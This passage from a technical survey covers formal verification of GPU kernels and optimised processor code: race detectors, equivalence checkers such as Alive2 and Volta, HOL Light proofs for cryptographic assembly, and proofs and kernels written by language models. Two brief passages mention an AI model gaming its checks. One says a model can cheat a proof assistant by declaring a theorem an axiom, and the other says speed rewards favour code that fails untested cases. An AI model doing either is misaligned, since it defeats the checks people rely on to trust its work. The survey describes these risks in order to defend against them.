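Suppose each thread t executes x[t] = x[t+1]. Thread s reads location s + 1, and thread t writes location t. GPUVerify passes the question of whether these can coincide to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The formula here is

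s ≠ t and s + 1 = t,

which s = 0 and t = 1 satisfy, so the kernel has a race. If every thread first reads its neighbour's value into a register, then waits at a barrier and only then writes, the reads and writes fall into different phases. The only remaining conflict is between two writes, which would require s ≠ t and s = t. That is impossible, so the corrected kernel is race-free.

The threads that GPUVerify leaves out may also have written to shared memory, so to remain sound, the tool assumes that a read from shared memory can return any value. If a kernel reads an index from shared memory and then writes to the location with that index, GPUVerify has to allow for two threads reading the same index, even if the kernel made all the indices different, and it then reports a race that can't happen. Donaldson says such kernels were a minority in practice. For some of them, users could write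 extra statements by hand about the contents of shared memory.

Proving that a loop is free of races requires an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. If 256 threads work through a long array together, thread t may handle entries t, t + 256, t + 512 and so on. The invariant is then that the index always leaves remainder t when divided by 256, so no two threads handle the same entry. GPUVerify generates many candidate invariants from common patterns of memory access and discards those it can't prove, until it can prove all the remaining ones together. If a necessary invariant is missing, it reports a possible race that at first looks just like a real one. Running time was also unpredictable, since switching solvers could change it dramatically and simplifying a program could make its proof much slower.

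GPUVerify also checks for barrier divergence, which occurs when only some threads of a block reach a barrier, or when they reach different ones. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016), a paper on how GPUVerify finds its invariants, lists barrier divergence and data races as typical errors in GPU kernels. The attention kernel of Oliaro and colleagues hung for a similar reason, although the instruction in that case applied to a warp instead of a whole block.

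Later tools try to reduce the false alarms. Faial records where each thread reads and writes but not the values, which makes its analysis faster. *Provable GPU Data-Races in Static Race Detection* (2022) identifies a restricted class of kernels for which Faial's verdicts are exact, so every alarm is a real race. For other kernels, omitting the values can still cause errors. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) gives an example that a related tool, FaialAA, gets wrong. Each thread t stores the number t in M[t], reads it back as x and writes to M[x]. Since x equals t, each thread writes only to its own location, but a tool that doesn't track the value of x can't rule out two threads accessing the same location. The paper's own tool, Volta, treats the thread number as a constant, which makes x constant too, and correctly finds no race. Volta also found the races that FaialAA had detected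 in two widely used code bases, OpenMM and Megatron-LM, and proved the corrected versions free of races.

### Barriers that count bytes

Kernels for recent NVIDIA chips often violate GPUVerify's assumption about synchronisation. A thread can start copying a tile or multiplying two matrices on separate hardware and continue before that work finishes, so it can even race with its own earlier instruction. These kernels use a barrier with two counters, one for threads yet to arrive and one for bytes yet to be copied. The barrier opens when both reach zero, then resets for the next round.

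Wu and colleagues show how such a barrier can open too early. A thread announces a copy of a bytes, which also counts as its arrival, and starts the copy. It then announces and starts a second copy, of b bytes. If the second announcement comes before the first copy finishes, the counters go through

(1, 0) → (0, a) → (0, a + b) → (0, b) → (0, 0),

and the barrier opens once both tiles are in place. But if the first copy finishes before the second announcement, the counters go from (0, a) straight to (0, 0). The barrier opens, and the multiplication may read the second tile before it has arrived. Announcing both copies at once prevents this.

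SentryWard, Wu and colleagues' verifier, simulates the kernel once and records which counter updates belong to each round. It then checks whether some of a round's updates could bring both counters to zero before the rest occur. If every barrier behaves the same way under all timings, the tool can build one graph of which events must precede which. It requires the graph to order every pair of conflicting accesses, and every use of temporary memory to finish before the kernel releases that memory. This extends the footprint condition to kernels that don't divide neatly into phases.

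SentryWard verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers. The verification included a comparison with a reference and took a median of 14.9 seconds. The tool flagged another 64 configurations, with 18 potential races, 8 faults in how barriers synchronise, 33 problems with the lifetime of memory or barriers, and 5 uses of undefined behaviour. It couldn't handle another 17 because they had branches that depend on the input data. The 64 are not all separate bugs, since ten variants of one FlashAttention kernel share a single problem, and the paper gives no rate of false alarms. However, developers confirmed and fixed faults in CUTLASS (NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication), FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM.

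Each verdict holds for one set of tensor sizes and one launch configuration. SentryWard also assumes that all threads see a write immediately. Real GPUs don't guarantee this without instructions called fences, so the tool won't detect a missing fence.

The same analysis can find barriers that a kernel doesn't need. Wu and colleagues removed synchronisation from 83 of 95 kernels wherever the checks still passed. This eliminated 37.7% of the synchronisation points that the 95 kernels execute. The running time of the 83 fell by a median of only 1.0% and at most 15%, so removing barriers on a guess usually gains little speed.

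### Races that do no harm

Some races can't affect the result. In a softmax kernel that LARK rejected (see the section on machine-checked proofs), one thread reads a cell that another may be writing, then discards the value. In one FlashInfer kernel, several threads store the same number in the same place. Both kernels fail the footprint condition, because it depends only on where threads read and write.

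Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) give a more debatable example in *ProofWright*, a kernel by GPT-4.1 that applies the sigmoid function to N numbers. Each thread handles four numbers, and the first thread of each block handles any left over at the end. They say that blocks write to the same locations when N is not a multiple of 4. In the printed code, however, the first thread of block k starts k × B places into the remainder, where B is the number of threads per block. At most three numbers remain, so two blocks can write to the same location only if B is 1 or 2. With 256 threads per block, only block 0 processes any of the remaining numbers. Even when blocks do write to the same location, they write the same value.

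Chatterjee and colleagues report that racecheck failed to detect this race, but racecheck doesn't cover global memory, where the output is stored. The race also wouldn't have occurred with blocks of ordinary size, so whether the kernel is faulty depends on which launches its contract permits.

Even harmless races are worth rejecting, because their harmlessness can depend on the compiler. In a CUTLASS example, a thread signals that temporary memory may be released while its own read from that memory may still be in progress. Wu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's current compiler already inserts the missing wait, so correcting the source leaves the machine code unchanged, but a later compiler might not insert it. Races are also often easy to fix. In the FlashInfer kernel, letting one thread do the storing was enough. The strict condition does exclude some legitimate designs, such as kernels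 whose blocks pass data to each other within a launch. A tool that follows the actual order of events suits those kernels better. For other generated kernels, asking for a version without the race is usually easier than arguing that the race is safe.

### Annotations written by a model

VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, uses permissions to rule out races. A thread that holds permission 1 for a memory location may write to it, and a thread with a smaller share may only read it. The shares for one location never add up to more than 1, so while one thread can write there, no other can read or write. Threads can redistribute their permissions at a barrier. For a kernel that multiplies two N × N matrices A and B and stores the result in C, the annotations let every thread read all of A and B, and let the thread for row r and column k write only C[r·N + k]. VerCors must then prove that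 different threads write to different entries and that all these entries lie inside the array.

Writing these annotations takes expertise, so Chatterjee and colleagues gave the job to a language model. Wrong annotations can make the proof fail, but they can't make VerCors accept a kernel that breaks its stated contract. The model's prompt contains shortened documentation, worked examples, a list of typical errors with their fixes, and a guide that the model wrote from ten annotated kernels. The model extended the guide after each success, and people reviewed the changes. This guide was essential. With the documentation and examples but no guide, the model verified at most 13 kernels, and without any of this material it verified none.

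With the full prompt, ProofWright established memory and thread safety for 74 of 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for KernelBench's single operations. It averaged about three minutes per kernel on a laptop. It succeeded on every kernel for element-wise operations, pooling and cumulative sums or products, but on only some of those for matrix multiplication, normalisation and reductions.

For 17 of the other 26 kernels, the annotations looked reasonable but the solver behaved erratically. Most of these kernels compute addresses with products of two unknowns, such as r × N, which SMT solvers handle poorly. In one matrix multiplication, the loop added four products per pass. Every access was in bounds, but VerCors failed on the full line and succeeded when the researchers deleted two of the products. They eventually verified the original by limiting the facts that the solver could use at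 that point. In the remaining 9 cases, the model didn't find the right permissions or VerCors lacked a feature. One of these kernels calculates cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, and takes its addresses from the input data. The researchers attributed none of the 26 failures to a fault in a kernel, so a failed proof here is only weak evidence of a bug.

Each of the 74 successes also holds only under a contract that the model wrote itself, which often fixes the block size, for example at 256 threads. Chatterjee and colleagues checked that the contracts were not trivially impossible to satisfy, but not that they were as general as possible. Anyone who relies on a verdict therefore has to check that the real launch meets the contract. VerCors can do this too if given a sample of the calling program. VerCors also doesn't support the instructions for NVIDIA's matrix units, so it can't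 verify the fastest matrix and attention kernels.

ProofWright proved equivalence with the PyTorch operation for only 14 of the 100 kernels. These are element-wise kernels such as ReLU, in which each thread computes one output independently. For three loss functions, it verified the first of two kernels but not the second, which adds up the results. The model first proves in Rocq, a proof assistant, that a formula for the kernel equals a formal definition of the PyTorch operation. It then translates the formula into an annotation that VerCors checks against the code. No tool verifies this translation, so the researchers compared the formula and the annotation by hand.

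The paper's printed ReLU example shows how the translation can go wrong. The Rocq proof is about (x + |x|)/2, which equals ReLU, but the annotation and the kernel both contain x + |x|/2, which gives 1.5 instead of 1 for an input of 1. This may be only a misprint, but VerCors would accept such a kernel because the code matches the annotation.

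## Checking optimised processor code bit by bit

Code for an ordinary processor often avoids two difficulties of checking GPU kernels. Much of it runs in a single thread, so it has no data races. Code that uses only integers also has no floating-point rounding, so two programs for the same job must return the same bits for every input, and comparing them needs no tolerance. Equivalence is simplest to check when the code also has no loops.

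Take two ways of averaging two 8-bit numbers, rounding down. One is (x + y) >> 1, where >> 1 shifts the binary digits one place to the right and so halves the number. The other is (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1), where AND keeps the digits that are 1 in both numbers and XOR those that are 1 in exactly one. For 200 and 100, the sum is 300, but 8 bits hold at most 255, so only 300 − 256 = 44 remains and the first formula gives 22. The second gives 64 + 86 = 150. It is always right, because a digit that both numbers share counts twice in their sum and any other digit counts once:

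x + y = 2 · (x AND y) + (x XOR y).

A computer can try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers in an instant. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, which would take about 10^22 years to try at a billion pairs per second. Random pairs would still expose the overflow in the first formula quickly, since about half of them trigger it, but tests that use only small numbers, such as positions in an array, would never expose it.

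An SMT solver gets a question instead of a list of inputs:

are there 64-bit numbers x and y with (x + y) >> 1 ≠ (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1)?

One valid answer is x = y = 2^63, for which the first formula returns 0 and the second returns 2^63. Confirming the second formula requires the left side to use a 65-bit sum, which can't overflow. The solver then reports that no such pair exists, and this result covers all 2^128 cases.

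Many solvers work by bit-blasting, which replaces each number with its separate bits and each operation with a circuit. When adding x and y, bit i of the sum is 1 if an odd number of x_i, y_i and the incoming carry are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The solver then searches over true-or-false variables. A 64-bit addition takes only 64 such steps, but a multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, and division is also hard for the solver. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (x / y) · y ≤ x, where the division rounds down. People can see at a glance that this holds, but a widely used checker called Alive2 found no answer for 32-bit numbers within two hours.

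### Checking each output instead of the optimiser

Compilers replace code with faster code, and sometimes they introduce errors. One remedy is to prove that the compiler always preserves the properties that matter, as *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) does. Another is translation validation, which checks each output separately. After every rewrite, a checker compares the new code with the old and either proves the replacement correct, finds an input on which it goes wrong, or reaches no conclusion. The verdict doesn't depend on the optimiser being correct.

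This suits language models well, since the checker needs only the two programs. The drawback is that every output needs a new check.

Alive2 works on LLVM IR, the language LLVM compilers use to represent a program between source code and machine code. It turns the original and optimised versions of a function into formulas, then uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the optimised version behaves incorrectly. LLVM's developers use it to check proposed optimisations. Alive2 checks only the IR, so the final translation to machine code must still be trusted, as it must for checks on PTX.

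Alive2 checks refinement, a condition slightly weaker than equality, because programming languages leave the results of some operations undefined and optimisers exploit this freedom. In Liao and colleagues' definition, the new version may do anything where the old version does something that permits arbitrary behaviour, such as dividing by zero. Where the old version returns "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless result, the new one may return any value. Everywhere else it must return the same value. Refinement can therefore hold in one direction only. Suppose the addition in (x + y) >> 1 is flagged as never overflowing, so that an overflow produces poison. A compiler may then replace this formula with the second one, but not the reverse, which would turn a good result into poison.

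In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) used Alive2 to check code written by GPT-4. The model had to vectorise 149 short C loops over integer arrays, which means rewriting them with instructions that process eight 32-bit integers at once. It had up to 100 attempts at each loop, and for 125 loops at least one attempt matched the original on random inputs. The researchers passed these to Alive2 and retried the undecided ones with two simplifications. One unrolls the original loop in the C code, so that eight copies of its body correspond to one pass of the vector loop. The other checks one array position at a time, for loops whose passes don't depend on each other.

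| Check | Loops | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2 after unrolling in C | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| One array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

Of the 125 programs that had passed the tests, Alive2 proved 57 correct and 37 incorrect. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

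One refuted program shows what the tests missed. The original loop reads an entry of an array c only when the corresponding entry of b is not positive. GPT-4's version always reads eight entries of c and discards those it doesn't need. Reading an entry that the original skips can lead to undefined behaviour, for example if c is too short, but a test run may not reveal this. If the contract guarantees that all of c is readable, the program may be acceptable, so some of the 37 refutations may not matter in practice.

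The 57 proofs also assume that the number of passes is a multiple of eight, so they don't cover leftover entries, and that the arrays don't overlap. Overlap can change the result. If a loop computes a[i] = b[i] + 1 and b starts one place before a in memory, then b[i] is the same location as a[i−1]. Each pass of the original loop therefore uses the result of the previous one, whereas the vector version reads eight old values at once. Alive2 also unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, and in this study it examined only a single pass of the vector loop.

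### What loops add

Checking only one pass of a loop can miss errors. Another of the 149 loops increases a number s by 2 on each pass and then stores a[i] = s · b[i]. GPT-4's vector version computes eight entries per pass, using the multipliers 2, 4, …, 16, and adds 16 to each multiplier after every pass. Without that addition, the first eight entries would still be right, but nearly all later ones would be wrong. A check of one pass would miss the error, though an ordinary test on a longer array would catch it.

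If a loop has a known maximum number of passes, a checker can unroll it completely. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark of program pairs, includes a loop that counts the 1s in a number bit by bit and a version that uses a single instruction. The shorter version came from a superoptimiser, a program that searches for the fastest code with the same behaviour. The superoptimiser also verified that the two versions are equivalent.

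The benchmark's superoptimiser is STOKE, and *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012) describes how it checks loop-free x86 code. Both versions start with the same register and memory contents. The solver looks for a starting state from which they leave different values in the places that later code will read. Representing the whole memory would be impractical, so the formula contains only the addresses that the code accesses, with the rule that equal addresses hold equal values:

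addr₁ = addr₂ ⟹ val₁ = val₂.

A loop without a known limit calls for induction. The checker needs points at which to compare the two programs and a relation between their states that holds whenever they reach those points. In the example with the multipliers, the natural points are after every eight passes of the original loop and every single pass of the vector loop. The relation is that both programs have reached the same index i, their arrays are equal, and

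m_k = s + 2k for k = 1, …, 8,

where m_k is the k-th multiplier in the vector version. This holds at the start, where s = 0 and the multipliers are 2 to 16. If it holds at one comparison point, then both programs store (s + 2k) · b[i + k − 1] in the next eight places, s grows by 16 and so does every multiplier, and the relation holds again at the next point. When the loops end, the arrays are equal. Each of these steps concerns code without loops, so a solver can check it by STOKE's method. Together they cover every array length that is a multiple of eight. The version that forgets to add 16 fails at the second step.

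A person or a tool has to find the comparison points and the relation. *KestRel* (2024) generates many ways of interleaving the two programs, runs them from random starting states and uses the recorded runs to choose an interleaving. A poor choice can make the proof fail even if the programs are equivalent.

These bit-by-bit checks depend on exact arithmetic. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, so checkers for GPU kernels, described in the next section, often calculate with real numbers instead.

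### Cryptographic assembly

Proving optimised machine code correct is most developed as a practice in cryptography. Cryptographic routines run constantly and have exact mathematical definitions, and errors in them can compromise security. s2n-bignum is Amazon's library for arithmetic on very large integers, written in assembly for ARM and x86 processors. Each routine has a theorem, checked by the proof assistant HOL Light, that resembles the general statement in the section on specifications. If the routine's bytes are in memory and its inputs are in the right places, the processor eventually reaches a state in which the output is mathematically correct and only the listed registers and memory regions have changed. The theorem is about the machine code itself, and the developers check its bytes against the file that the build produces, so the proof doesn't rely on a compiler or assembler.

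To prove such a theorem, an engineer divides the routine at chosen instructions and states what must be true at each division. HOL Light then executes each piece symbolically, using a formal model of the processor's instructions, and simplifies the resulting formulas. The engineer's statements supply the contracts that optimised code lacks, but the proofs are long. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, count 615 routines with 1,013 proven properties and 860,000 lines of proof, or about 850 lines per property. Checking a finished proof can take from milliseconds for a small lemma to several hours for the largest routines.

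Fast routines are harder to prove correct than slow ones because the instructions for different steps are mixed together. Engineers can therefore prove a simpler, slower version correct and then show that the fast one is equivalent to it. Only the first proof involves difficult mathematics. This works well with SLOTHY, a tool that uses constraint solving to find fast arrangements of instructions. When SLOTHY produces a new version of an elliptic-curve routine, HOL Light can check the equivalence automatically, and nobody has to understand the new arrangement. Amazon Web Services' *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a hand-optimised encryption routine that works on five blocks of data at once. The routine was too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness, but it now has a HOL Light proof.

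CryptOpt also separates the search from the check. It searches randomly through assembly programs and times them on the target processor, while an equivalence checker compares the result with the original program. The checker has a correctness proof in Coq, now called Rocq. A language model could replace the random search without adding anything that must be trusted, although the checker would reject any rewrite too different from the original for it to prove equivalent.

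The open-source library mlkem-native applies the methods of s2n-bignum to ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. HOL Light proofs cover all its assembly for 64-bit ARM and x86, including ARM code optimised with SLOTHY. The abstract of Amazon Web Services' conference talk *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the library runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on Amazon's Graviton processors.

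One of its theorems concerns the number-theoretic transform, a variant of the Fourier transform that works with remainders modulo 3,329. If every input is between −8,191 and 8,191, every output is between −23,594 and 23,594 and has the correct remainder. Several numbers in that range have the same remainder, so the theorem doesn't determine the exact bits. A check that required the same bits as a reference would reject some correct versions of this routine.

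Cryptographic code must return the right output without leaking secrets. Mazzucato and colleagues compare two routines that test whether a secret key equals some other data. One stops at the first difference, and the other always goes through the whole key. They return the same results, but an attacker who times the routine that stops early can find where the difference lies and reconstruct the key piece by piece. An optimiser rewarded for speed would tend to choose that routine, and an ordinary equivalence check would accept it. Since late 2025, s2n-bignum has also included proofs that neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secret data. The same proofs rule out reads outside the permitted memory, which the correctness theorems alone don't.

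Both projects publish lists of what their proofs don't cover. People wrote the processor model by hand from the manufacturers' manuals, so it could contain mistakes. To help catch them, every run of s2n-bignum's automatic tests executes random instructions for 30 minutes on eight processor cores, both in the model and on real hardware. The model treats each instruction as a single step, so the proofs also assume that the processor's microcode is correct, which a later section covers. A project that imports the assembly source and assembles it again may also get different bytes from those in the proof. Some x86 assemblers, for example, swap the operands of certain additions to save space, and no automatic check compares the result with the verified bytes.

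No theorem covers mlkem-native as a whole. The C code that calls the assembly has been proved memory-safe and free of overflow, but not proved to compute ML-KEM correctly. Those proofs use a different tool, CBMC, and developers manually keep its version of each assembly contract consistent with the HOL Light version.

### Proofs written by models

The effort of writing these proofs has been the main obstacle to using them more widely, and language models have started to reduce it. In the talk on mlkem-native, Kostic and Chapman (2026) say that Amazon's engineers wrote all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For ML-DSA, a related digital signature standard, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and proof of ML-KEM's number-theoretic transform along with the ML-DSA code, and asked for the missing proof. The model wrote a draft, which an engineer corrected with its help. The transform and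 its inverse took two weeks. A second routine, which selects random numbers within a permitted range, took one week, with the model running HOL Light itself and an engineer steering it. The ML-KEM version of that routine has 150 lines of code and 2,800 lines of proof. Kostic and Chapman don't say how long the same work would have taken by hand, and in both cases the model had a closely related proof to copy from.

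Without such help, models did much worse. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the library's theorems and lemmas into 2,284 separate tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4.4% of them at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. It had one attempt at each task and couldn't run HOL Light, and its prompt contained the statement to prove and one small worked example. The result is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do if it had access to the code, similar proofs and error messages.

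A model can also cheat in a proof assistant, for example by declaring the theorem an axiom. Rao and colleagues compare HOL Light's list of axioms before and after each submission, and reject any proof that changes it. They also check that each answer is a single valid expression, so that a model can't include other commands.

Liao and colleagues use a language model for rewrites that are hard to check with Alive2. Their system, Trivet, divides a refinement claim into cases by fixed rules, proves the routine ones itself and leaves the others to GPT-5.5, which writes proofs in Lean. The model also looks for counterexamples at the same time, and Lean checks both. On 148 LLVM rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It took 339 seconds on the division example on which Alive2 had timed out. Alive2 proved 20 of 30 valid rewrites without loops and with fixed-size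 numbers, half of them chosen because they are hard for Alive2. It took less than a second on each of the easy ones, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

One of Trivet's cases involves a loop that the rewrite removes. Starting with x = ⌊n/a⌋ and q = 0, the loop subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q until x is smaller than b, and then returns q. The replacement divides n by a · b directly. GPT-5.5 had to supply the statement that holds on every pass,

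q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a · b)⌋,

which means that the subtractions already done and those still to come add up to the final answer. With it, the proof covers any number of passes. Trivet doesn't yet handle memory accesses or floating-point numbers, so it couldn't check GPT-4's vectorised loops. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) applies AI-assisted proofs of this kind to programs translated from one language into another.

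Failed proofs can also expose mistakes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an agent that worked on the ML-KEM code of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The code checked at run time that an intermediate value x was smaller than a constant Q. The agent found an input for which x equals Q, and then proved the corrected claim, x ≤ Q. An outside audit independently found the same mistake.

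### Assembly rewritten by models

Language models can also optimise assembly directly. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models a C program and the assembly that the compiler gcc produces from it at its highest optimisation level, and asked for a faster version. They collected 8,072 such programs, averaging 130 lines of assembly, and trained a small open model on most of them using reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if the new code failed any test, and otherwise equal to the speedup.

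On 200 programs kept out of training, the trained model's code passed all tests for 95.0% of them and ran 1.46 times as fast as gcc's on average. Code that failed a test or ran more slowly than gcc's counted as a speedup of 1. Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 models tested without this training, passed for 51.5% of the programs, with an average speedup of 1.43.

The 95.0% is a pass rate on a finite set of tests, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge only approximates equivalence. They report that the tests execute 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches, but an executed line can still be wrong for untested values. For example, any test that reaches (x + y) >> 1 executes the whole line, whether or not the sum overflows. As with GPU kernels, the reward also favours fast code that mishandles untested cases. The 37 vectorised loops that passed random tests and then failed Alive2 show that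 the gap between passing tests and being equivalent can be large, but they came from a different model and task, so they can't provide an error rate for SuperCoder.

Wei and colleagues chose tests because earlier superoptimisers with formal checks could handle only small programs without loops. That limit is an obstacle for many of their programs, but partial checking would still help. A checker could compare each rewrite with gcc's assembly, one stretch between loop boundaries at a time, and try to find a relation between the two versions for each loop. If it could not show that they match, the system could keep gcc's version, as it already does when a test fails. This would lose some speed but would not let a wrong program through.

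## Checking GPU kernels for equivalence with a reference

The outputs of two correct kernels for the same operation often differ in their last digits, so the bit-by-bit checks of the previous section would reject most optimised GPU kernels. Equivalence checkers for GPU code compare formulas instead. They execute the kernel and its reference symbolically, on variables rather than numbers, and treat every floating-point operation as exact arithmetic on real numbers. This gives two formulas for each output cell, one from the kernel and one from the reference, in the same input variables. If the formulas are equal in every cell, the kernel computes the required function.

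### A wrong pairing in vLLM

Vu and Tan illustrate the method with a bug in a vLLM kernel for rotary embedding. This operation encodes a token's position by grouping the numbers of a vector into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle that depends on the position. Some models pair each number with its neighbour, while others pair each number in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. vLLM used the second pairing for GPT-J, which needs neighbours to be paired.

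In this example, the vector is x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, and c₀ and s₀ are the cosine and sine of the first angle. The checker goes through the faulty kernel's PTX code and keeps a formula for each register.

| Instructions | Resulting formula |
|---|---|
| load c₀ and x₀, multiply | c₀x₀ |
| load s₀ and x₂, multiply | s₀x₂ |
| subtract, store in output cell 0 | c₀x₀ − s₀x₂ |

The reference does the same arithmetic but reads x₁ where the kernel reads x₂, so its formula is c₀x₀ − s₀x₁. The difference between the two is

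(c₀x₀ − s₀x₂) − (c₀x₀ − s₀x₁) = s₀(x₁ − x₂).

With s₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the difference is 1, so these numbers separate the kernels.

An ordinary test against the right reference would also catch this bug on almost any random input. It would miss the bug only when s₀ = 0 or x₁ = x₂, as the formula shows. At position 0 every angle is zero and therefore every sine is too, so a test with a single token at that position would pass.

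The method needs no tolerance because adding the same numbers in a different order gives an equal formula, and even a tiny real difference remains visible. For example, the FlagGems routine that adds ε instead of subtracting it leaves a difference of 2ε in the formula. The checker can also treat the old contents of uninitialised memory as variables, and it records the address of every write, including writes outside the output.

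### What exact arithmetic gives up

These checkers treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, which don't round or overflow, so they miss any fault that comes only from rounding or overflow. For example, a softmax kernel can compute e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all e^(xⱼ) directly, or it can first subtract the largest entry M from every xᵢ. Over the real numbers the two results are equal, because the factor e^(−M) cancels, so these checkers accept either version as a replacement for the other. But in 32-bit arithmetic, e^x overflows when x exceeds about 88.7. For an entry of 100, the direct version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the version that subtracts M returns the right answer.

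The checker would also accept the RMS normalisation that squares 300 in 16 bits, and the normalisation kernel that loses accuracy by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If threads add to a total in the order they arrive, the formula is the same for every order, so the checker doesn't detect that the last digits vary between runs. Kernels that pass still need the numerical tests from the earlier sections.

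In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues justify treating tensor values as real numbers by noting that developers and compilers already do so when they optimise.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) presents a specialised checker for the order of additions. It works out from the PTX code how a kernel combines the terms of a sum, and so whether two compiled versions return the same bits. On 51,152 compiled configurations for NVIDIA's GB300, hardware runs confirmed the equivalences it certified. The checker sometimes treats equivalent configurations as different, and on most kernels it reports up to 2.5 times as many distinct groups of configurations as there really are. It can keep an automatic search from changing a kernel's rounding, but it can't compare a kernel with a reference that adds in a different order.

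In other cases exact arithmetic is too strict. For example, GELU has an exact definition and a widely used approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent. The two are mathematically different, even where a user would accept either. Biberstein and colleagues let users of their checker, Dirigo, declare such pairs equal. Users still have to decide how much error is acceptable, but they do so by listing permitted replacements.

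The same question arises with an early tool that Taneja, St. John and Serrino presented in June 2026 in *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*. It translates a PyTorch or Triton kernel and its baseline into formulas for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. On KernelBench's single operations, it proved 16 optimised kernels equivalent and confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a constant with too few digits, whose effect was about a hundredth of a typical tolerance. A contract that allows ordinary rounding might well permit that. The tool is practical for straight-line kernels without loops, which the researchers say language models commonly produce.

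### Volta and its guarantee

Driscoll and colleagues built a tool called Volta and proved what its verdicts mean. Volta accepts only kernels whose thread count, tensor sizes, memory addresses and branch outcomes are all known before launch, so none of these can depend on the values in the tensors. It can then unroll every loop and turn each thread into a fixed list of instructions. Kernels for matrix products, convolutions and attention usually meet these conditions. Kernels that select the k largest entries don't, because the entries' values determine which ones are swapped. Volta checks the conditions itself and stops with an error if a kernel violates them. It doesn't support the asynchronous copies that the fastest recent kernels rely on.

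Volta executes a block by running one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next thread, and so on. Like GPUVerify, it can examine just one thread order because it reports any data race. It also reports deadlocks. Driscoll and colleagues prove that examining one order in this way is enough for their class of kernels, and the proof assistant Agda has checked the central step of the proof.

Volta then has to decide whether two formulas are equal. For formulas built from addition, multiplication and exponentials, it brings the difference into the form

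p₁·e^(h₁) + p₂·e^(h₂) + … + pₘ·e^(hₘ),

where each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs. The exponents are all different and have no constant term, since a factor such as e^(x+1) can be written as e · e^x. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this sum is zero for every input only if every p is the zero polynomial.

In the simplest case, with a single variable x, one exponent, hₘ, eventually exceeds all the others by an ever larger amount as x grows. Dividing the sum by e^(hₘ) leaves pₘ plus terms that shrink towards zero. If the sum is always zero, pₘ must also tend to zero, which only the zero polynomial does. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. Volta can therefore decide equality by multiplying everything out and checking whether any nonzero coefficients remain.

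FlashAttention's version of softmax is a good example. It reads a row once and keeps a running maximum, so it has to rescale its total whenever the maximum changes. For three numbers, with M₁ = max(x₀, x₁) and M₂ = max(M₁, x₂), the denominator is

(e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁)) · e^(M₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂).

Multiplying out removes M₁ and leaves e^(−M₂) · (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)). The numerator for the first entry is e^(x₀−M₂), so e^(−M₂) cancels too, leaving the ordinary softmax. Volta does not need to determine which number is the largest.

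For kernels and formulas of these kinds, the method is sound and complete over the real numbers. This guarantee doesn't cover exponentials inside exponentials, as when one softmax feeds another. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which RMS normalisation needs. The proof covers the method but not the program that implements it, so that program must still be trusted.

A more important limit in practice is that Volta compares only the kernel's first block with the reference's first block. The kernel and reference must therefore divide the work among blocks in the same way, which rules out many optimisations. Volta would also miss a mistake in how the last block handles a remainder, because the first block usually has a full share of the work.

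Volta can check realistic code within these limits. It proved six optimised versions of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product equivalent to a simple one, and did the same for three versions of FlashAttention. None of its checks took more than three minutes. It also verified a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds to 1.8 times PyTorch's speed, and three matrix products written by Anthropic's Claude Code. It accepted the first four versions of the code in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers, and rejected the last three, which assume that the threads of a warp always run in step. NVIDIA no longer guarantees this.

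The special procedure for exponentials is useful. Volta took about 6.4 seconds to check a single output cell of FlashAttention, and typically less than 0.1 seconds for a further cell because it could reuse earlier results. On the same cell, Z3 stopped without an answer after three seconds. When Driscoll and colleagues added the rule that e^x · e^y = e^(x+y), it ran for more than five minutes and still stopped without an answer. Z3 easily checked kernels without exponentials.

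### Random tests modulo a prime

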